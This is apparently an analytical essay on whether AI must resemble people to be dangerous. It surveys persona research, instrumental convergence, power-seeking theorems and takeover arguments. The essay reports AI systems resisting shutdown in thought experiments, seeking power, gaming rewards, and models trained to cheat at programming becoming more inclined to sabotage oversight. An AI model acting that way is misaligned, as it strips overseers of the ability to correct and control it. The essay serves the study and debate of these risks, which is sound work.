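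The coin-flip test counts against the opposite extreme. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means a probability puzzle, which Claude prefers, and tails means a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The tendency to predict the preferred outcome persisted when the researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides. The base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

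At that point the model is writing the user's words. A pure simulator should predict that a user's coin is fair, so post-training has changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's lines. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes.

The model may instead have learned to steer away from harmful text, without having anything like a wish about the coin. Post-trained models avoid some harmful text wherever it appears, and "tails" leads towards such text. Testing pairs of harmless tasks, one that Claude likes and one that it doesn't, would help to separate these explanations. Under either explanation, the preference that appears outside the conversation is the Assistant's own, and the result shows no sign of an alien aim.

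A weakness of the persona selection model is that it can accommodate much contrary evidence. When a language model ranks 9.11 above 9.9, Marks and colleagues blame the network's limited ability to portray a competent character. They compare it to a novelist whose scientist says that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know better. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic. But if humanlike behaviour supports the persona selection model and strange behaviour counts as poor acting, it is hard to say what would refute it. Its most persuasive successes are definite predictions, such as that training on insecure code should not harm the Assistant's character if the prompts ask for insecure code.

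### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a model can predict people without resembling them. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She has to know them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict particular writers rather than an average one. Learning to predict them does not make her drunk. Being drunk would make her thinking sloppy, and she might confuse one drunk with another, so any process that adjusted her brain to improve her predictions would keep her sober.

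Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why human experience misleads us here. People often predict what an angry person will do by becoming slightly angry themselves and noticing what they want to do. This works because human brains share the same basic structure, so one can serve as a model for another. A network does not start out resembling a human brain, so it has to learn about anger from the outside. They expect it to find ways to predict angry behavior without being angry. They say an AI trained only on humanity's kindest words would still be giving a performance, even if it moved its readers to tears.

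The argument is sound but limited. A base model must be able to continue the words of both an angry man and the calm friend who answers him, so it cannot simply share the state of whoever is speaking. The emotion that *Whether, Not Which* found in base models is information about a text, and we can't use a probe to determine whether anything in the network feels it.

But drunkenness is an unusually favourable example, because it interferes with the actress's work. Many other traits don't, so a kind or ambitious actress can predict drunks as well as anyone. Some abilities can't be imitated well without having them, since nobody can reliably predict a chess master's moves without being able to find good moves. Likewise, a network that portrays a character who makes effective plans has to produce effective plans. If the system can also send emails and run programs, its actions have the same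 consequences whether or not anyone behind the character intends them.

The actress also had a life before she took the job, with friends, opinions and a reason to want her fee, and she will return to it after the show. A network has no similar life, because everything it does comes from training. The analogy shows that a network can play a human character without having a human-like mind, but it doesn't show that the network has some other mind behind the character. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what lies behind it as unknown and "not very human-like at all", and the second claim needs evidence beyond the analogy.

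Post-training also changes the actress's situation, because she now plays one part almost all the time and training adjusts her according to how well that character behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might make her more like the role, but say that someone would have to argue for it. *Story Imprinting* cites relevant evidence from Sofroniew and colleagues, who extracted patterns for various emotions from stories about people and found that these patterns predict the Assistant's preferences and can change them. The parts of the network that represent other people's feelings therefore help determine what the Assistant chooses. A defender of the actress argument could answer that good actors use their knowledge of other people in the same way.

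Tice and colleagues (2026), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, added more descriptions of well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining text, and the resulting assistant behaved better. This does not settle which interpretation is right either, because Yudkowsky and Soares could call the improvement a better performance. Only a situation in which the character and the network would act differently could distinguish the two interpretations.

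Much of this dispute arises because the two sides describe different things. Marks and colleagues find the Assistant human-like, but warn that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network that portrays it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the network. Both descriptions can be true, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being one. The two sides still disagree about whether the network has aims that could override the character's. The persona selection model supports the convergence claim for motives only if the network has no such aims. If they do exist, reinforcement learning is a more likely source of them than learning to predict text.

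### What reinforcement learning can add

Reinforcement learning can produce purposeful behaviour without human examples. In 2017, Silver and colleagues described networks that started with random parameters and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by playing against themselves. Marks and colleagues accept that no persona can be driving such a system, because it never learned to simulate anyone.

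This proves that agency doesn't have to come from human text, but a board game is a small world with exact rules. A language model also begins reinforcement learning with everything it learned from pretraining, and what it learns next depends on that starting point. In a common form of the method, developers reward good responses but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result gives each response y a probability of

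P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r(y) is the reward for the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence. When the penalty is strong, training mostly selects among responses the model was already likely to give.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem in a familiar way 99% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. The other 1% of the time, it uses a method no person would think of and earns 1. If β is 1, the trained model uses the strange method less than 2% of the time. If β is 0.1, that share rises to 60%, and if β is 0.05, it exceeds 99%. Heavy optimisation can therefore turn a rare, inhuman approach into the normal one. But a response with an initial probability of zero would stay at zero, and in practice a model can learn only from attempts it makes.

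Many developers go further and think post-training mainly draws out abilities a model already had. A base model can write excellent code, for instance, but often writes mediocre code because its training text contained so much mediocre code. If this view is right, most of what a finished assistant does still comes from human text. The evidence Marks and colleagues cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pretraining text. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities the base models did not have.

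These findings conflict less than they might seem to, because some skills may be easier to add than others. They also concern skills, not aims. An actor can learn to fence for a part without becoming a different person, and a model might learn superhuman programming while the Assistant's character stays the same. Training could also change what a model pursues without teaching it any new skill, as emergent misalignment shows.

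Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about motives, because they also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving bad advice or insecure code. A reward is a number, so it carries far less information than a written example of bad behaviour. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a persona such as a "bad boy". Reinforcement learning seems to have selected an existing character that fitted the reward, rather than creating new aims.

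A human-like character could easily fit that reward, however, since people who enjoy giving bad advice are a familiar type. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it showed none of the broad malice that their main test measures, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The "toxic persona" feature was also more active than before, so the model may have taken on only part of a character.

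Marks and colleagues expect personas to be less useful when no character could plausibly earn the reward, for example when an AI has to interpret data from industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories at once. They also expect much longer reinforcement learning to give aims from outside any persona more opportunity to develop. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. Pachocki doubts that personas would survive heavy optimisation. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that even a persona with good values would not develop into a superintelligence the way a human would, so its values might not develop as ours would.

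Each new generation of models also learns from text about earlier models, some of it written by those models. Marks and colleagues think this may gradually give models a fuller idea of what an AI assistant is like. Later assistants might then remain recognisable characters while relying less on human ones. Someone who knew the earlier assistants could predict the later ones' behaviour fairly well, even where it no longer resembled a person's.

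### Whether written reasoning stays close to ordinary language

Reinforcement learning could also change the language in which models reason. When training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning before it doesn't have to stay readable, and a private shorthand might work better. Researchers call such a shorthand neuralese.

Marks and colleagues think that if the network treats the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, it should keep writing what a thoughtful person might, in ordinary language. They see no reason to expect this if the network treats the reasoning as a calculation that helps it produce the Assistant's reply. They do not know which it does.

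The experiments with o3-mini offer some evidence that a model's reasoning can stay readable through reinforcement learning. After the additional training, the reasoning was still clear enough for another model to count how often it mentioned personas other than ChatGPT. But the researchers did not set out to measure changes in language, they excluded later versions of the models that had become too incoherent, and o3-mini is much less capable than current models. Language models' difficulty with rare ciphers may also mean that they do not easily abandon familiar ways of writing, although longer training could change this.

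A model's reasoning can be easy to read and still not determine its answer. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model reasoned in plain language and correctly concluded that the equation was true. It then began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect, before correcting itself in the next sentence.

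## The argument for danger that assumes no likeness

The best-known argument that AI could be dangerous is older than today's language models and does not depend on personas. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. According to instrumental convergence, the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for many different final goals. If both are true, a very capable AI could come into conflict with people because it wanted something else and they were in the way, even if it did not hate them or want to rule them.

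This argument would refute one version of the dependence claim, that AI is dangerous only if it resembles us. It would fail to do so if it depends on an unnoticed assumption that AI has human traits.

### A robot that only wants to play chess

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. More computing power would improve its game, so it has a reason to break into other machines. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a future version without that goal would play less chess. These aims follow from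 the robot's goal and its ability to plan, even though nobody programmed them in.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. His argument is meant to hold for any goal and any kind of program, including neural networks.

Bostrom (2012) sets out two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first is that intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, can serve almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The second claim is that some means are useful for most goals. Bostrom expects these to include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology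 and more resources.

An AI with a modest goal could still keep using resources indefinitely. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the AI and it has no other use for the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

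Neither account relies on the AI having human drives. Omohundro does compare the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, but only to describe its behaviour, not to explain it. Bostrom objects even to the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Filing tax returns helps people achieve many of their other goals, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. People tend to value their own survival for its own sake, while an AI might value it only as a means to its goal. If it could copy itself, it might not care which copy survived, as long as one went on pursuing that goal.

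### A fork with four end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a reward to each state. They then ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

Suppose an AI can either shut down for good, which is a single end state, or keep running and choose later among three other end states. Only the end state matters to its goal, and the values of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so the best plan is to keep running with probability 3/4. With n open states instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 states.

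The same reasoning works without random draws. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 different orders, and the "off" state gets the highest value in only six of them. The theorems use this kind of reshuffling to show that, under certain conditions, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the choice that leaves more options open as favour the other. The researchers apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player caught by a ghost can do nothing more. For most reward functions, the best plan avoids immediate capture, even though most of those functions are very different from the game's real score.

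Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent can expect if it starts there. E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward one step later is worth only γ times its full amount to the agent. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state with three options has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

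The tendency comes entirely from the layout of the choices, so the proof doesn't rely on fear, ambition or any other human trait. But the example makes strong assumptions about goals and planning. It treats every goal as equally likely, while developers usually try to give a system a good one. If training had taught the AI to dislike disobeying its operators, and all three open states required it to disobey, those states would all have low values and the figure of 3/4 would no longer apply.

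The results also assume that the AI is patient and plans perfectly. An agent that cared only about its next step would be equally likely to make either choice. Even for a patient agent, the position with the most power can be a detour. In one of the researchers' examples, going to the more powerful of two positions is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. The researchers say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from perfect plans to the imperfect ones that real systems learn.

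### How strong the bias is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI might have randomly chosen desires, and asks what it would be likely to do. If the AI has n choices, Gallow counts any choice with a probability above 1/n as favoured, which is a low bar for showing instrumental convergence. Even so, Gallow finds only three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the AI's desires and choices that offer more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

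If an AI's desires are random, it is as likely to prefer a world in which it has shut down as one in which it has not. Survival has an advantage only when it gives the AI more options. More resources don't always help an AI get what it wants. An AI that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to develop advanced technology.

The bias against leaving things to chance can be small. Suppose an AI can choose outcome A, outcome B or a coin flip between C and D, and the values of all four are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coin flip is the best choice 7 times in 24 (about 29%), compared with a third if there were no bias. It is best slightly less often because the average of two values is less likely to be very high than a single value is.

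Keeping options open often means leaving more to chance, so these two biases can conflict. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow admits to having no idea which would be stronger in a given decision. In the example with four end states, keeping running is the better choice 3/4 of the time only if the AI can steer to the state it wants. If it would instead land in one of the three open states at random, and the values were again spread evenly, keeping running would be the better choice only half the time. More capable systems can presumably steer better, so the bias toward keeping options open may grow with ability.

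Gallow's model has its own weakness. It treats the values of different worlds as unrelated, but real goals have patterns. An AI that wants paperclips will value most worlds with many paperclips above most worlds with few, and resources help it reach the better ones. Random desires would rarely have such a pattern, so the model may understate how useful resources are. Both the theorems and Gallow's model depend on how one counts possible goals, and neither way of counting describes how developers produce an AI's goals.

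Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the argument for catastrophe needs much more than the claim that power helps with most goals. It must also show that AI systems are likely to pursue power, and to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Even a very useful thing may not be worth pursuing. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without trying to destroy all their rivals.

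Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, if an action promotes a goal merely by making success slightly more likely, then almost any action might promote the goal without being worth taking.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence, arguing that it is a better guide to AI systems' behaviour when they have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This seems right, because a small gain in power may not justify the effort and risk of pursuing it, while near-total power would allow an AI to achieve almost anything it wanted. An AI's behaviour when it has little to gain may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave when it has a great deal to gain.

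### Whether human traits enter unnoticed

In this debate, the sceptics sometimes rely on likeness to humans more than those who fear power-seeking AI do, although some critics think this fear comes from projecting human ambition onto machines. The person in the bank example doesn't rob the bank because other values hold them back. An AI might have similar values, but only if someone put them there or it learned them from people. The example therefore doesn't show that an AI will have such restraint, though Thorstad is right that those who predict catastrophe must show that it will be missing or too weak.

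In the original argument, AI does have some features that people also have, most importantly that it pursues aims in the wider world over a long time. Chess programs play far better than any person, but they don't resist being switched off, because they plan only for the position on the board. Omohundro's robot is different because it can model its own future and act outside the game. People do this, but so do companies, which can pursue a plan for longer than any employee stays. Having this in common with people is a much weaker likeness than sharing our emotions or ambitions.

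The argument also tends to assume that an AI's preferences are consistent. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. They could keep spending money to travel in circles without ever being better off by their own standards. A self-improving AI would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would eventually act as if it maximised expected utility. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the action with the highest total.

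Bostrom is less certain of this. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them may take effort. The assumption also doesn't fit most people, who have inconsistent preferences and seldom calculate expected utilities. If anything, the AI in the classic argument is less like us than real AI systems may turn out to be.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

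Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, and the conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human existence.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes human control must have general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a goal that something else has set. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

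Müller and Cannon think that using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not save the argument. General intelligence includes the ability to think about one's goals and change them. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a poor way to live, and a generally intelligent AI should be able to do the same. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might be like a program that plays Go brilliantly but has no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon question how such a system would become a threat to humanity.

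Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. If it is broad enough, it covers every skill an AI might need to achieve its goal, including reasoning about ethics. The AI could think about whether to change its goal, but it would judge the options by its present goal, the only standard it has. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it had.

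The exceptions involve bargaining. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find, unless the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems. In return, the stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal because that is now the best way to get paperclips.

Häggström treats moral beliefs similarly. A Go-playing AI could understand the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. But if the AI takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false in that sense, and greater intelligence would not make the AI believe it. Häggström leaves open whether there are objective moral facts that would change this. Bostrom argues that even if such facts exist, an AI could be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to grasp them.

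The reply works well for an AI with one clear final goal, but partly because of how such an AI is defined. Häggström says that if a paperclip maximiser gave up paperclips for moral reasons, that would show it had never really been a paperclip maximiser. People do change their goals after reflection, and Häggström's explanation is that we don't clearly know what our final goals are. A language model trained on human writing may be unclear in the same way, so reflection might change its goals too. That would make its behaviour harder to predict, but not necessarily better, because reasoning has also led people to support terrible causes.

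*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges another part of the reply by arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow does find a bias towards preserving them. If this bias exists but is weak, an AI could be both hard to correct and liable to change its goals.

Müller and Cannon's objection does not make the classic argument invalid, because the argument does not require general intelligence in their sense. An AI that never questions its goals could still plan, persuade and program better than people. As Pachocki observes, it need only surpass people in enough respects. Expecting it to think about its goals as we do assumes a likeness to human minds that the classic argument does not assume.

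### Whether wanting requires consciousness

Another objection is that nothing can want anything unless it has a self or an inner life. If AI has neither, then talk about its goals is anthropomorphism, and the argument fails at the outset. Gallow raises a milder doubt, noting that most of our technology performs tasks without wanting to and asking why an AI that manages someone's finances should need desires.

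The classic argument assumes only that an AI wants things in the sense that it chooses actions that further a goal. A chess program probably feels nothing about winning, but it takes its opponent's queen when that helps it win, and the best way to predict its next move is to ask what would help. If a system plans around obstacles in the same way outside the game, it can do harm whether or not it feels anything. The argument doesn't require a lasting self either. Bostrom describes AI systems that swap memories and skills so freely that they form a "functional soup" rather than a society of separate persons. Such systems could still all work towards the same ends.

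In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen separates intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, from phenomenal consciousness, what experience feels like from the inside. VanRullen imagines making an AI conscious without changing its intelligence. The AI could do nothing it couldn't do before, so the change would not directly make it more dangerous. VanRullen also quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which you examine a program and predict that running it would destroy humanity. Learning that the program would also be conscious gives you no reason to change that prediction.

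VanRullen describes two ways in which consciousness could still matter. A conscious AI might feel empathy and be less willing to hurt people. Or consciousness might be necessary for high intelligence. In the second case, a lack of consciousness would protect us only by limiting AI's abilities, which developers can measure without settling what consciousness is.

Some dispute that today's AI lacks desires in the fuller sense. According to Cappelen and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever consider sufficiently sophisticated systems, including current language models, to be agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. The risk argument doesn't depend on who is right, but the objection raises the more practical question of whether trained systems have goals stable enough for the argument to apply to them.

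### Possible goals and the goals that training produces

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so we can't infer from it which ones developers will build. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues separately that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist and that people could build AI with a wide range of goals. Even the second claim does not establish which goals are likely.

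Training makes some goals much more likely than others. Gallow notes that if we train an AI for a task, it seems more likely to want to do that task than something picked at random. This makes danger less likely than if goals were random, but it does not guarantee safety, because training can reward something slightly different from what the developers want. Thorstad describes an agent that earned reward for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but also came to value the keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

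Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophes, because the systems that made them were very simple, while language models understand a great deal about human morality. Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and its only goal was to cure cancer. It suggested sensible strategies. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said it would not, because its goal was to save lives.

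The exchange shows that GPT-4o understands why the plan is wrong. An AI now seems less likely to misread "cure cancer" as permission to kill than it did when researchers imagined having to write every goal as code. But a model can understand a value without acting on it. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers, although it could presumably still recognize what people consider wrong.

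That result also supports a practical version of the orthogonality thesis. A short period of training changed GPT-4o's apparent aims but left much of its ability intact. However, the new aims were those of a familiar kind of villain, not the strange ones in the classic examples. Bostrom expected simple goals, such as making paperclips, to be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. But the first step of training a language model produces a wide range of human-like characters, and developers then have to choose among them.

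Bostrom allowed that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. A language model learns from what people have written, so we may be able to infer some of its motives from ours too, even though it isn't a copy of anyone's brain. The more we can infer this way, the less we learn about the model by imagining goals drawn at random.

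### Consistent and erratic errors

An AI may also have no stable goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models make the same mistakes each time or different ones. A system that pursued the wrong goal competently should fail in a consistent way, while a "hot mess" would fail unpredictably. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, gave models the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

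error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the erratic part. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

For programming tasks, each attempt's score depended on whether the code passed a set of tests. Suppose there is only one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A model that passes on 20% of its attempts has an average error of 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 below the target, so bias² is 0.64, and the remaining 0.16 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.8, or 20%. A better model that passes on 90% of its attempts has an average error of 0.1, with bias² of 0.01 and variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

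The better model is therefore more "incoherent", although it fails much less often. With a single test, the measure equals the pass rate. A model that fails every time also counts as perfectly consistent, even if it writes a different wrong program on each attempt. A model can score high because it has few errors left and those are occasional slips, which most people would not call a hot mess.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In all of these tests, the models' errors were more erratic when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The shorter and longer attempts were similarly accurate, so differences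 in accuracy do not explain the result.

In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their consistent errors shrank faster than their erratic ones, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

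Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The classic argument requires an AI to carry out long plans, which give errors time to build up. An AI could have a good plan for taking over a power grid and still fail because of a mistake partway through.

However, the study measures how reliably models do a task, which is different from how stable their goals are. A chess player who blunders at random still wants to win every game. Most of the tasks had a correct answer and no competing goal, so they gave little chance to see a model pursue one. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the training objectives for these tasks were probably not significantly misspecified. They expect that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, consistent errors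 will become the larger part of its error as it improves.

Erratic errors are also easier to reduce than a wrong goal. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging doesn't work for irreversible actions, but an agent can check its work and correct mistakes before they spread. Letting models reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more chances to notice their mistakes.

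The safety questions come closest to testing instrumental convergence. An AI with a strong and stable interest in staying switched on should respond to the prospect of disconnection in much the same way each time. In one example, Sonnet 4 responded differently on almost every attempt. This is only weak evidence against a fixed aim of survival in that model, because an answer to a hypothetical question may not match what a model would do. All these models date from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

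### What today's models show

The coin-flip test suggests that models can have fairly stable preferences. But models drift away from their usual character in some conversations and pick up odd habits from short stories. None of these models looks much like an agent that maximises a single goal.

An AI with a mixture of aims could still be dangerous. When researchers trained a model to cheat at programming, it became more likely to sabotage oversight. If several of an AI's aims would each be easier to achieve without supervision, it could have a reason to avoid supervision even without one overriding goal. Instrumental convergence may therefore apply to a "vague mishmash of desires", though more weakly, because some of those desires may favour obedience or concern for people.

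Current models have not tried to take over the world, but this is weak evidence about what more powerful ones would do. A model that predicts it would probably fail has little reason to try, even if the power would be useful to it. If instrumental convergence mainly predicts behaviour when near-total power is within reach, developers cannot safely test its most important prediction.

Developers are also training agents to work for longer without help. To do this, an agent has to keep pursuing a goal, plan around obstacles and correct its mistakes. Better agents will therefore fit the assumptions of the classic argument more closely, whether or not they become more like people.

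## The argument that unfamiliar motives make AI dangerous

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an intelligent system could have. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares go further and predict that today's training methods will produce strange goals, and that a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone. Of the main arguments for AI risk, theirs relies most openly on a difference between human and AI minds.

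### From strange drives to catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out the book's central argument in four steps:

1. Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such a system would like best is one that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could get the world it likes best, because it could take over and then pursue its aims to the extreme.
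4. Anyone who builds a superintelligence with current methods will therefore bring about a takeover and a worthless world.

This argument, like the one from instrumental convergence, doesn't require the AI to dislike anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect".

Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is made of concepts that people have, even if no person would have that motive. An AI's desire for as many paperclips as possible would count, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched ours. A strange motive would be one that our concepts don't quite fit, such as an attraction to whatever mixture of tone, length and flattery happened to earn high ratings.

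Carlsmith regards the book's argument as a version of an older one, in which AI is dangerous unless its motives are exactly right. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) recounts Yudkowsky's example of an AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom, which might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. The claim that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong values leads to a worthless world is known as the fragility of value. If this is true, an AI could be very like us and still be fatal because of a single flaw.

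The older argument does not require an AI's motives to be strange, but strangeness makes its conclusion easier to reach. Yudkowsky has said that the book puts little weight on fragility, the claim that even a small difference from human motives would be fatal, because current technology is too crude to produce an AI that comes so close to matching them. The further an AI's motives are from ours, the less it matters whether that claim is true.

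### What the comparison with evolution supports

Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction of strange drives by comparing AI training with natural selection. Selection kept the genes that led to more descendants, much as training keeps the parameters that earn a better score. Neither process checks what the resulting creature wants. People came to want sex and rich food, which usually helped our ancestors have descendants, but they did not come to want descendants above all else. The difference became obvious when technology gave people new options, such as condoms and ice cream. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* uses the comparison to warn against the intuitive idea that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AI.

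This comparison relies on a similarity between natural selection and AI training to support the conclusion that a trained mind will not want what its training rewarded. It doesn't yet show that AI will be unlike people, because friendship and sympathy are also by-products of selection, and a similar process might produce them again. To explain why it probably won't, Yudkowsky and Soares point to differences between selection and training.

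*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, argues that natural selection had to work through a bottleneck. The human genome has 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, calculates after every batch of text how a small change to each of billions or trillions of parameters would affect the network's predictions. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

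The human genome was too small to encode complete instructions for when to lie, and our ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. It was simpler for natural selection to produce people who cared about honesty. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a network, so it can make the network seem honest in many kinds of situations without making it care about honesty.

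*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, offers a similar explanation of how sympathy evolved, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit is a guess. On this account, early humans predicted one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and they came to feel some of what they imagined. That is why we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI has to learn about pain from the outside, like the actress who studies drunks while sober. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a robot arm, which works without the blood that a human arm needs.

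Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that the language models of 2024 were shallow in a way unlike anything in biology. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four successive steps in each, so it computes a token in roughly 500 steps, although it does billions of operations in parallel. A network like this might rely on an enormous number of memorised patterns where a person would think something through. But models can take more steps by writing out their reasoning, and in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that newer models already seemed less shallow.

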